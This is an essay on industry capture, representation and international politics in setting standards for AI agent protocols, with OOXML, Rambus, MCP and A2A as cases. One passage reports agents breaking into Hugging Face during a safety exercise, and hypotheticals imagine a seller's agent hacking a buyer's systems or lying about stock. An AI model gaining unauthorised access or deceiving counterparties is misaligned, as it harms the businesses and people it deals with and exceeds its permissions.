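Suppose a developer that sells agents to coffee roasters proposes that a claim about stock should bind the seller only if the seller's agent marks it as binding. This would be capture if café chains would have insisted on the opposite default, and the developer got its way because its employee wrote the draft and the chains could not afford to attend the meetings. It would not be capture if the developer persuaded buyers with good technical reasons, even if it profited because clearer rules led to more trade.

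A convincing accusation of capture therefore needs evidence that the result differs from what wider participation would have produced, and evidence of a channel that explains the difference. Evidence of a different result is usually indirect, because nobody can rerun a committee with wider participation. It might come from comparing newcomers' votes with those of long-standing members, or from another body's text on the same subject. Counting company employees on a committee reveals a possible channel but does not show that the result would have been different without them.

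### Fees and votes

Where anyone who pays a fee can vote, a company can encourage its business partners to join. Critics accused Microsoft of doing this for its document format, Office Open XML (OOXML). Ecma International, an industry standards association, submitted OOXML to ISO and IEC's joint committee, JTC 1, in December 2006. OOXML failed the first ballot, which closed on 2 September 2007. According to the ISO statement in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007), 53% of participating members' votes were in favour, when two thirds were needed, and 26% of all votes were against, when at most a quarter was allowed.

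Eleven countries had moved from observer to P-member in the months, and often days, before the ballot closed. Updegrove (2007), a lawyer who criticised the process in *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due*, counted nine of them voting for OOXML, one against and one abstaining. Leenaars, in *ooXML*, reported 14 votes against among JTC 1's original 30 P-members. Together with the official 53%, these figures imply the following split, excluding abstentions.

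| P-members | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 30 | 8 | 14 | 36% |
| Eleven newcomers | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| All | 17 | 15 | 53% |

Some national committees also grew suddenly. Linux Magazine's *Microsoft’s Behavior in OOXML Proceedings to Undergo Investigation by EU Commission* reports that Italy's went from four members to 85. In Sweden, 23 members joined late, some only the day before the vote, according to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007). The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007) reports that the Swedish committee then backed OOXML by 25 votes to six, with three abstentions.

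In *Open XML*, Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had emailed two partner companies to ask them to take part, and had mentioned marketing activities and extra support. It said the employee withdrew the message within hours and the vote was unaffected. It also said IBM had urged many of the same companies to join and vote no, and that Google had joined late. The Swedish institute annulled the vote, apparently because one participant had voted twice. The institute then abstained.

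OOXML passed on the second attempt. A five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008 addressed the 3,500 comments that national bodies had submitted, and the national bodies then had 30 days to change their votes. In the final vote, 75% of P-members' votes were in favour and 14% of all votes were against (ISO, 2008). Microsoft's *Open XML Overwhelmingly Approved as an ISO / IEC standard (IS 29500)* gives the P-members' vote as 24 to eight. ISO and IEC later rejected appeals from Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela.

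The newcomers do not fully explain the second result. Only eight P-members voted no in 2008, so at least six of the 14 original members that had opposed OOXML must have stopped opposing it. If the newcomers voted as they had in 2007, the other P-members favoured OOXML by 15 to seven, or 68%, which would have been just enough for approval. The evidence of capture is therefore stronger for the 2007 ballot, which OOXML lost. Pressure may have contributed to the approval in 2008, but so may changes to the text.

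The recruitment also harmed work unrelated to OOXML. A ballot in the subcommittee for document formats counted only if half the P-members voted, and most of the newcomers stopped voting. BetaNews' *Open XML Negatively Impacting ISO Standards Body* (2007) describes a proposal on another format that failed that October because 24 countries did not respond, although nobody voted against it. Rick Jelliffe, who disputed Updegrove's account, replied that 11 countries that had joined somewhat earlier had no record of voting on other drafts either. By his count, they had split evenly on OOXML, so the members interested only in OOXML were not all on Microsoft's side.

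### Staff time and editorships

Even where companies can't buy votes, they can pay people to attend meetings and write drafts. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, lists 143 people apparently involved in JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. Of these, 55% represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions in a meeting, and later realising that they all had the same line manager.

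The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called industry's majority a "functional feature" of highly technical standards and said more than 200 experts had registered. A year later, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to a March 2025 questionnaire.

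The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with industry. Counting them as independent, as they may have described themselves in the questionnaire, would lower the corporate share of its sample to 38%. The organization found most of its names on LinkedIn, and the committee's own membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. A published list of employers and consultants' clients would do much to settle the question.

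Writing the standards also matters more than attending the meetings. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also the editor for the corresponding European project. An expert on both committees described a "big push" from large US companies to reuse the international text. The dispute delayed the European work by more than a year, but the companies did not get what they wanted, as the Commission found the text unsuitable.

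Research on the IETF suggests that an author's reputation can matter as much as the text. In *Status, Quality, and Attention*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) used the fact that emails announcing new drafts replaced some authors' names with "et al." when the volume was unusually high. They found that visible names could explain up to three quarters of the publication gap between high-status authors and others. The effect disappeared for drafts that had already passed an initial screening. A company that hires well-known engineers may therefore gain attention for weak proposals, but closer review seems to reduce the advantage.

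### The reference implementation

A reference implementation is a working program that other developers use as a model for how to apply a standard. Its owner can leave part of the standard vague, so that developers have to copy what the program does. The draft of OOXML included a setting called "autoSpaceLikeWord95" for imitating the spacing in an old version of Microsoft Word, but did not fully describe that spacing. Rivals had to study Microsoft's product to follow the supposedly open format.

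The same could happen with agents. If a standard required an agent to keep "relevant" messages, most developers would probably copy whatever the leading software kit kept by default. A kit that kept orders but deleted sellers' earlier claims about stock would favour sellers, even if the committee had never voted on which messages to keep.

### Undisclosed patents

Rambus, which designs computer memory, belonged to JEDEC, the industry's standards body, from 1992 to 1996. It did not tell the other members that it was seeking patents on technology they were considering for their standards. After manufacturers had built their products around those standards, Rambus demanded royalties. The FTC ruled in 2006 that Rambus had unlawfully acquired monopoly power.

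Despite clear evidence of secrecy, a federal appeals court overturned the ruling in 2008. The FTC had concluded that if JEDEC had known more, it would have either chosen other technology or made Rambus promise reasonable royalties. The court held that losing the chance of such a promise did not by itself harm competition, and that the FTC had not shown that JEDEC would have chosen other technology. In Europe, Rambus agreed in 2009 to charge no royalties on chips that followed the two oldest standards and at most 1.5% on later generations.

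Companies can also time their patents around a standards committee's meetings. In *Just-in-Time Patents and the Development of Standards* (2015), Kang and Bekkers studied mobile phone standards and found that companies filed patents of low technical merit shortly before meetings, then sent the inventors to negotiate the patented technology into the standard.

### Choice of venue

A large company can take its proposal to a different standards body if one is likely to object. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that more than a third of the standards under development at JTC 21 closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Consumer and labour groups that had secured a place in the European process had no automatic place in the international one, and as a result many decisions were made before they could take part. Leiponen (2008) found in *Competing Through Cooperation* that companies active in outside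 industry consortia had more influence over mobile phone specifications in the formal standards body.

A company may also benefit if no standards body takes up a subject. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about regulatory capture. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel for industry influence, and 13 named advocacy. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals. This evidence is only experts' impressions, but it draws attention to a kind of capture that is hard to detect, because if a committee never discusses bluffing by AI agents, there is no rejected draft to compare with the final text.

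### Who holds power over agent protocols

The main agent protocols have several of these channels. The A2A seats listed in the table date from August 2025, when IBM joined the project. When the Agentic AI Foundation took over A2A a year later, it did not say whether those seats would remain.

| Where | Who has formal power or writes the draft | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation's board | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have guaranteed seats | The board does not decide MCP's text |
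| MCP | Two lead maintainers have a veto, and at least one works for Anthropic; an OpenAI employee is a core maintainer | Anyone may copy and alter the protocol |
| A2A | Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow each had a seat on its steering committee | Anyone may copy and alter the protocol |
| IETF's agentproto proposal | Huawei, Cisco, Alibaba, Nokia and China Mobile employed at least eight of the nine proponents | The wider IETF can reject the charter |

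Five of the eight companies in the Agentic AI Foundation's top tier develop frontier models. All eight companies on A2A's committee sell agents or the software and services that businesses use to run them. None sat on the committee mainly as a buyer of agents, and none represented people who deal with other companies' agents.

At the IETF, employees of the five companies in the table gave all the presentations on the proposed work in Vienna, according to the IETF's draft minutes. Although these proponents controlled the draft, participants then rejected their scope, which is a good sign that the IETF can resist capture.

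The evidence of capture in A2A and MCP is also incomplete. A2A's loose rule on message histories suits a seller that may later want to deny a promise, but the designers may have wanted to save storage or protect privacy. The evidence would be much stronger if buyers had proposed a signed record and the committee had rejected it without a good reason. Removing sessions from MCP caused trouble for some outside operators, but a more representative group might have made the same technical choice.

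### Whether standards need dominant firms

Developers can reply that a standard protects people only if it is implemented, and that getting it adopted requires giving developers influence over it. WHATWG's success against the W3C supports this argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict rule prevents 80% of false claims about stock by the agents that follow it, but developers apply it to only 30% of agents. If all agents would otherwise make false claims equally often, the rule prevents 24% of them overall. A weaker compromise that prevents 40% of false claims by the agents that follow it, but covers 90% of agents, prevents 36% overall and so protects buyers better.

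The calculation changes if large buyers insist on the strict rule. If their pressure raised coverage to 60%, the rule would prevent 48% of false claims. Developers' reluctance is therefore a reason to look for other ways to increase adoption before weakening the rule. A committee can also consult developers on whether something can be built without letting them decide whether it should be.

A dominant firm's support for a standard does not guarantee implementation. Microsoft backed the ISO standard for Office Open XML, but Office could not save documents in the standard's strict form until the 2013 version, five years after the vote to approve it.

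### Which remedies would work

A limit of one vote per company would not have prevented the recruitment in Sweden if the newcomers were separate companies. A waiting period, like the diamond club's probation, would have worked better, but a committee that made a café association wait two years could miss its objection to a bad draft. Caps on company votes also have little effect at MCP, where maintainers make the decisions, or at A2A, where each company already had one seat. For a rule on conduct, capping the share of seats held by any one interest group would help more. The American National Standards Institute's usual benchmark for safety standards is that no interest group should hold more than a third of the seats.

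**Patent disclosure** is most useful for message formats, identity systems and other technology that a company might patent. The duty to disclose should cover pending applications and set a consequence for members who stay silent, such as having to license the patent free to everyone who follows the standard. Disclosure would do little for a rule against bluffing, where the danger is that the rule will be too weak rather than that a member will later demand royalties.

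**The right to copy and alter.** A2A's open licence lets a group of buyers publish its own version if the maintainers ignore them. For a message format, this right is useful mostly as a threat, since a version that few agents understand has little value. The right could be more useful for rules on conduct. A café association could copy a standard, make every claim about stock binding by default, and put the new text in its members' contracts with roasters. Roasters would still have to accept the contracts, and too many versions would cause confusion. ISO's copyright, by contrast, generally prevents outsiders from publishing altered versions of its standards without permission.

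**Public funding.** The Commission told the Ombudsman that it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to a consumer organisation, €833,000 to an environmental one and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation, for work on all standards, not just AI. An organisation for small businesses received €1.65 million and now leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so a funded group can gain a leading role. For agents, public money could pay people to draft rules on conduct as well as comment on developers' drafts. Karen Yeung and a co-author named Shaw would go further and have the Commission preside over politically disputed digital standards through common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would reduce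 companies' control of the drafting, but they could still lobby the Commission.

**Independent conformity tests** would do the most to protect a rule on conduct after publication, provided that sellers do not choose and pay the testers. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this arrangement at industrial plants in Gujarat, India, by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Agent developers could pay into a similar fund, which would send auditors to compare a roaster's signed claims with its warehouse records. The test writers would also need to be independent of the developers, because even an honest auditor could certify an agent that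 lies about stock if the test doesn't cover stock.

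## Who is represented when agent standards are set

A customer may pay more for coffee because of a setting in the software that ordered the beans. She did not choose that setting and probably doesn't know it exists. The bodies that write agent standards differ widely in how easily someone could object on her behalf.

### Who has a stake in the coffee order

At least five groups have an interest in how the café chain's agent and the roaster's agent deal with each other:

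- **Users**, such as the café chain, whose agents follow the rule.
- **Third parties**, such as the chain's customers, who pay higher prices if a rule favours roasters.
- **Workers**, such as a packer at the roaster who has to stay late because the agents may bring a delivery forward at short notice.
- **Small deployers**, such as a one-person roastery that rents an agent and leaves its settings as they are. A large roaster can pay engineers to change them.
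- **Countries that import the technology.** A growers' cooperative in Kenya might have to sell its beans through an American agent, under rules that nobody in Kenya helped to write.

A single seat for "civil society" could not represent both the cooperative, which wants a high price for beans, and the chain's customers, who want cheap coffee.

### The argument for giving them a say

The case for wider representation has three premises:

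1. People whom a rule binds or harms have a claim to a say in it.
2. Rules between agents distribute gains and risks.
3. Developers do not speak for everyone whom these rules bind or harm.

If all three are true, a body that lets only developers decide is ignoring some people's legitimate claims.

Taken literally, the first premise would give almost everyone a say in almost everything. A more workable version gives people a stronger claim the more they stand to lose and the harder it is for them to avoid the rule. Having a say can mean getting advance notice, a chance to comment, a reasoned reply or a right of appeal, rather than a vote.

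The second premise is clearest for rules on conduct, though a message format can also favour one side. The third needs some qualification. Developers have a commercial reason to listen to their customers, so they may represent a large café chain fairly well. They have much less reason to represent the packer or the coffee drinker, who buy nothing from them.

### A default that shares the buyer's price limit

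Suppose a message format has a field for the highest price a buyer will pay, and a committee must decide whether agents fill it in by default. A chain buying coffee from a roaster will pay up to $300 a bag, and the roaster will accept as little as $240. If both limits stay private, the two companies settle on $270, but one negotiation in ten fails. If the roaster's agent can see the chain's limit, every negotiation succeeds and the price rises to $295.

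A third design could use a neutral program that receives both limits and tells the agents only whether a deal is possible. The program answers once per order, so the roaster cannot find the chain's limit by trying one figure after another. Suppose 97 of 100 negotiations then succeed at $270. All these numbers are illustrative, and each negotiation is for one bag.

| Result of 100 negotiations | Limits stay private | Seller sees buyer's limit | Neutral program |
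|---|---|---|---|
| Deals | 90 | 100 | 97 |
| Buyers' gain | $2,700 | $500 | $2,910 |
| Sellers' gain | $2,700 | $5,500 | $2,910 |
| Total gain | $5,400 | $6,000 | $5,820 |

A committee of companies that sell agents to roasters could choose the second design in good faith, because it produces the most deals and the largest total gain. A buyers' representative would point out that it leaves buyers $2,200 worse off than private limits do, and would have reason to look for something like the neutral program. Sellers gain enough from the second design to compensate buyers and still be better off, but a message format does not require them to.

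The default matters most to small buyers. A large chain's engineers would probably notice the field and switch it off, but a single café might never learn why it was paying more for coffee.

### Objections to wider participation

For a date format, a good result generally matters more than who has a seat on the committee, because everyone wants agents to read dates correctly and few people care who chose the order of the digits. But the price-limit example has no single best result. Someone has to decide whether to maximise the number of deals, the total gain or the buyers' gain, and a committee without buyers may not notice that it has made that choice. A seat does not guarantee a better result, because a delegate who cannot follow the technical argument would probably have missed the field too.

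Even when a standard is voluntary, some people affected by it can't simply ignore it. A café that rents an agent gets the default with it, and the café's customers never had a chance to accept or refuse.

Wider participation also takes time. If buyers and sellers negotiate 100 deals a month, delaying the second design by three months for consultation saves buyers $6,600 and costs sellers $8,400, a net loss of $1,800. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on how much weight each group's money gets. The committee could avoid most of this problem by publishing the format at once with the field empty by default, and consulting before it changes the default. Only clauses that shift money or risk from one group to another would need the longer process.

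### Who takes part in the IETF

Two sets of figures differ on where the IETF's participants come from. The IETF reports the regions of the more than 1,700 people who answered its 2025 community survey (IETF, 2025). *Global Standards, Local Voices*, a March 2026 presentation by Silva, Silva and colleagues, covers participation in IETF meetings over many years.

| Region | Survey answers, 2025 | Meeting participation |
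|---|---|---|
| North America | 35.9% | 49.2% |
| Europe | 40.6% | 20.9% |
| Asia | 11.2% | 16.9% |
| Africa | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Latin America | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Oceania | 2.7% | 1.0% |

The survey covers only people who chose to answer, including some who only use the mailing lists. The meeting figures include years when fewer people from outside North America and Europe took part, so they may understate Africa's and Latin America's current shares. Both regions' shares are small in the survey and in the meeting figures. Of those who answered the survey, 53.3% came from business, 9.2% from civil society and 8.3% from government.

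The IETF waives registration fees for many people who attend online. For the Vienna meeting in July 2026, 397 people used fee waivers to register remotely, accounting for 59% of remote registrations. The IETF also granted 14 of the 26 requests it received for waivers to attend in person. The meeting had 1,224 participants on site and 555 online, according to IETF (2026).

Free registration does not remove other barriers. In a 2023 survey, the IETF found that participants from Asia and Latin America rated their English much lower than others did, especially their spoken English. People from Africa and Latin America also mentioned the complexity of the IETF's procedures. A Kenyan cooperative that wanted to object to the price-limit default would face these barriers in addition to the months of work needed to follow a draft.

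### Developing countries in the ISO/IEC committee

In September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1 reported that developing countries made up more than a third of SC 42, the AI committee. That share includes observers as well as participating members, and observers made up about a third of the committee at the time. The figure therefore doesn't show how many developing countries are participating members, and it comes without a definition of "developing country".

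ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee, lists 25 countries as participating members for its May 2026 meeting. Thirteen are in Europe, two in Africa (Nigeria and South Africa) and one in Latin America (Brazil, the host). The list also includes India and China. This suggests better representation than most company consortia offer, but most African governments would still have to rely on others to raise their concerns.

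### Non-commercial members of the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation had 305 members by 22 October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). It had added 51 non-paying Associates since May. The latest group of Associates includes NIST, which runs the US government's agent initiative but has no vote in the foundation.

Some non-commercial members are not associates. The Gates Foundation paid for a Gold membership, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, paid for a Silver one. A charity can therefore buy more formal influence if it has the money, but few groups that represent coffee drinkers or packers do.

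The Associates named so far include Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, along with universities in Yemen, India and Brazil and a development organisation in Nepal. No trade union is among them. The Agentic AI Foundation lets Associates propose working groups, so Consumer Reports could seek one on defaults such as the shared price limit, but a company that disagreed would not need Consumer Reports' support.

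### What the EU's funded organisations can do without a vote

European law requires CEN and CENELEC to encourage and facilitate the participation of small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. The Commission helps pay for four organisations that represent these groups: Small Business Standards for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and the European Trade Union Confederation for workers.

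These organisations can send experts to committees, read drafts, propose wording and comment before a vote, but only the national standards bodies can vote. ANEC could show a committee how the price-limit default harms buyers and propose the neutral program, but it could not block the default. If the committee ignored it, ANEC could try to persuade national bodies to vote no. It could also complain to the Commission, which might refuse to cite the standard if the default conflicted with a legal requirement.

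This kind of influence depends more on expertise and persistence than on formal rights. Small Business Standards leads a JTC 21 working group, so it can affect a text long before anyone votes. A volunteer with the same right to comment would find this much harder.

Because these representatives are publicly funded, it is fair to ask who chose them. Small roasters did not elect Small Business Standards, and it may know little about coffee. However, its member associations can correct it, and its mandate is public. A committee could also ask traders directly about a particular clause instead of assuming that one organisation speaks for all of them.

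Some of these groups also take part in international standard-setting. ISO lists 29 outside organisations as working with SC 42, including Small Business Standards and the trade union confederation. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law takes part only at working-group level. The list also includes industry groups such as MedTech Europe, so being listed does not show that an organisation represents the public.

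### One state, one vote at the ITU

Each of the ITU's 194 member states has one vote. Africa's 54 states therefore hold more than a quarter of the votes, whereas participants from Africa account for less than 1% of participation in IETF meetings. Companies and universities can join the ITU's technical work for a fee, but they don't have a state's vote. Most technical standards pass by consensus, so the vote matters mainly because governments know that others could use it.

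The rule gives each state an equal vote regardless of population, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Each government also chooses its own delegates, who may come from a telecommunications ministry and have had no contact with coffee growers.

A state can also vote against the wishes of many of its own people. Suppose the ITU considered a rule requiring agents to send copies of their negotiations to a national regulator. A government that wanted to monitor its critics might vote for the rule even if journalists and traders there opposed it. At the ITU's 2012 treaty conference in Dubai, most civil-society groups could take part only if a government put them on its delegation, so groups that disagreed with their government had little chance of getting in.

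The ITU's focus groups are more open, because people from member countries can join even if their organisations are not members. A Kenyan growers' association could therefore contribute to the new group on identity and trust for agents. The group's reports are not standards, though, and the ITU's members decide what to do with them.

### Proposals from the Global South and civil society

Governments in the Global South have mostly asked for a larger role in AI governance as a whole. In April 2025, African countries at a summit in Kigali backed a declaration that included plans for a $60 billion AI fund and an African AI council. That July, the leaders of the BRICS countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa, called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. China has since courted many of the same countries with a new AI cooperation organisation. The Kigali and BRICS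 texts have no rules for how one company's agent should treat another's, so they offer little guidance on the price-limit default.

The February 2026 panel in India on US agent standards had an audience in the Global South but no speaker from the region. According to Digital Watch, Sihao Huang of the White House told the audience that standards should help people in India and Kenya who were "building on top of our AI products". Open formats could well help them, and could make it easier to change suppliers. But Huang described these countries as users of the standards, and the panel did not discuss giving them a share in the decisions.

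Consumer Reports has come closer to proposing how agents should behave. Since 2025 it has worked with Stanford University on "loyal agents", which would put their user's interests first. Such an agent would keep the café chain's price limit private unless revealing it helped the chain. But loyalty to the user would not protect the packer or the coffee drinker, because neither is the agent's user.

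Silva and colleagues found that fellowships led to a surge in the number of Brazilians at IETF meetings, and that university-run hubs for remote participants helped build local communities. They recommend combining institutional support, targeted funding and help for local communities. Next, they plan to study whether attending in person, writing to mailing lists or both helps people become standards authors. The answer would help a growers' association with a small budget decide whether to pay for a flight or for someone's time to read and write drafts.

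## International agreements and protocols divided by political bloc

The United States and China could agree on common rules for AI agents, but so far they have agreed only to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Without common rules, the two governments could require different message formats and different agent identities. A growers' cooperative in Kenya that sells coffee to one café chain in Chicago and another in Shanghai would then have to run two systems or give up a customer.

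### What governments could agree

Suppose the café chain is in Chicago and the roaster is in Kunming, in south-western China. Their governments could make it easier for the two agents to deal with each other in several ways:

- A treaty could oblige both countries to hold firms to what their agents promise. It would outlast a change of government, but it would be slow to negotiate and hard to amend.
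- Under mutual recognition of tests, each country would accept results from the other's laboratories. A laboratory in Kunming could test the roaster's agent against American requirements, so neither country would have to change its rules.
- Both countries could refer to the same technical standard in their laws, for example an ISO/IEC standard on agent identity.
- A political dialogue creates no legal duties, but officials can start one quickly and discuss subjects on which they are far apart.

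Some of the law for the coffee order already exists. A 1980 United Nations convention governs sales of goods between American and Chinese businesses unless they opt out. It gives a buyer who receives 12 bags instead of 18 remedies for the missing six. Both countries also enforce foreign arbitrators' awards under a 1958 convention. Neither convention mentions AI agents, but in 2024 the UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting. Courts applying it would not reject a contract merely because software made it, and would normally attribute the software's actions to whoever used it. The model law applies only where a legislature enacts it.

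These texts help once someone can prove that a promise exists. But the chain cannot use them to verify that a Chinese identity code belongs to the roaster, and they do not make a court in Kunming trust a log from Chicago. Governments could therefore achieve a good deal by recognising each other's identity records and logs as evidence, without first agreeing on what honest bargaining requires.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea from a session at Shanghai's AI conference in July. The argument was that countries can cooperate without common rules if they have shared vocabularies, adapters between their systems, and rules that settle whose law applies. The precedent given was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed how their warships should signal and keep clear of each other.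 That agreement combined a format for signals with commitments about conduct, as a cooperation standard for agents would. Breaches would be harder for agents to detect, however, because the chain's agent cannot see that a warehouse is empty the way a captain can see a ship steering toward him.

### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and China to AI. Both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange is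 due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

It is unclear whether that exchange took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Trump and Xi had already met again that month in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, but that meeting was separate from the official dialogue.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said after the Shenzhen talks that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

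The published plans for the dialogue mostly concern severe risks. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the summit, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as possible topics. A Chinese commentary by 玉渊谭天, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed grading risks, deciding which incidents to report and how quickly, and giving more countries a voice.

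The planned US-China channel for AI incidents comes closest to covering how agents behave. In July 2026, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

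If the roaster's agent broke into the chain's computers to find its price limit, the case would probably fall below any such threshold. The channel would not cover a broken promise, such as the agent sending 12 bags after promising 18. A broader agreement is also unlikely soon. Chan told The Straits Times in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

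### Two groups of countries

China has also set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The founding members reportedly include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

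Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues set out two readings of WAICO. In the first, China wants to set standards and make other countries depend on its technology before the United Nations produces anything binding. In the second, WAICO offers training and computing power that developing countries need, and could work alongside a fund that the UN Secretary-General has proposed. Graylin thinks the first reading is right about China's intent and the second is right about what WAICO would do. He therefore recommends that Western countries seek observer status and join technical work on evaluation instead of boycotting WAICO.

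WAICO has announced no activities concerning how one company's agent should treat another's. In July it had not yet produced a substantive work programme, so it could still take up the subject. A common identity code for its members would be a natural project, since China already has one and many members have no national scheme of their own.

The international network of government AI institutes has more experience with testing. It started work in November 2024 with ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In 2025, members ran a joint exercise that tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. That December, the network renamed itself to emphasise measurement and evaluation. Its work could support mutual recognition, because laboratories that have run the same test can compare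 their methods. But the exercise was about whether agents are safe to deploy, not whether they keep agreements with other companies' agents, and the network cannot force companies to follow rules.

The two memberships overlap. Brazil joined WAICO and also hosted the May 2026 meeting of ISO and IEC's joint committee. Countries like Brazil have good reason to resist choosing between the systems because their companies sell to both sides.

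### Why agents might divide

China's guidance series for connecting agents includes Chinese protocols, and the authorities reportedly plan to make the identity code compulsory. SESEC thinks China will very likely develop its agent protocols at home and then propose them to ISO, IEC and the ITU. The committees could combine the Chinese work with A2A into a common standard, or there could be a long contest if each side tries to get its own text approved.

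The industries that AI agents depend on are also separating. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and recently added limits on renting them through data centres in other countries. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the US-led Pax Silica initiative, which has 24 signatory countries and aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

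The separation is less complete than these policies suggest. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners abroad. In any case, the chain's agent can read an order no matter which chip the roaster's agent runs on, just as a browser can open a page from any make of server.

Separate hardware does more damage to commitments. Attestation, which could show that the roaster runs the agent a laboratory tested, usually relies on a secure chip, and American and Chinese buyers might not trust signatures from chips made in the other country. A laboratory also has to obtain a model to test it. Many Chinese models are open for anyone to download, but news reports in July said Beijing was considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones.

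Data rules have a similar effect. China reviews some data transfers to other countries, and the United States restricts transfers of Americans' bulk sensitive data to China. Neither set of rules would normally restrict a record of 18 bags of coffee, because it contains no personal information. But a recruiting agent's log could include thousands of applicants' details, and an arbitrator abroad might never be allowed to see that evidence.

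### Why they might stay connected

Chinese companies support the formats that American companies started. Huawei and Alibaba belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, and Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and the payment service Alipay introduced MCP services in 2025. A company that wants foreign customers has a strong reason to support the formats those customers use, even if it also supports others at home.

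Engineers from Chinese and Western companies jointly proposed the agent protocol at the IETF. Their dispute with the developers of MCP and A2A is more commercial and technical than political.

This cooperation also depends on permission from governments. After the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, some American companies held back from standards work that included it. The Commerce Department changed its export rules the next year so that American companies could share certain technology in that work. Membership could therefore change quickly if the American or Chinese government decided that working on common formats helped its rival too much.

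### WAPI and New IP

China has promoted its own network standards before. In 2003 it announced that wireless equipment sold in the country would have to use a Chinese security standard, WAPI, instead of the one in Wi-Fi. Only about two dozen Chinese companies had access to WAPI's secret encryption method, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with potential competitors. The United States objected, and Intel said it would stop supplying some wireless chips to China. In April 2004, China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

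China then submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC, whose members rejected it in 2006 and approved the rival design from IEEE. China kept WAPI as an extra national requirement. From 2009, its regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. The first iPhones officially sold in China had no Wi-Fi, but Apple later added both Wi-Fi and WAPI.

A compulsory identity code could have a similar outcome, with the roaster's agent holding both a Chinese code and a credential for use abroad. But adding WAPI to a phone required only engineering, whereas a foreign company that registers an agent may have to tell a Chinese provider who owns it and accept that the provider can suspend it. Some companies would rather leave the market than accept those terms.

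In 2019, Huawei and several Chinese partners presented a more ambitious plan at the ITU, called New IP, to redesign the internet's basic protocols. They said the existing protocols could not meet future needs such as holographic calls. Western governments and the IETF's leaders saw no need to replace protocols that engineers could extend. Critics also feared that the design would give states and network operators more control over users. The ITU never adopted New IP, although some of its ideas returned under other names.

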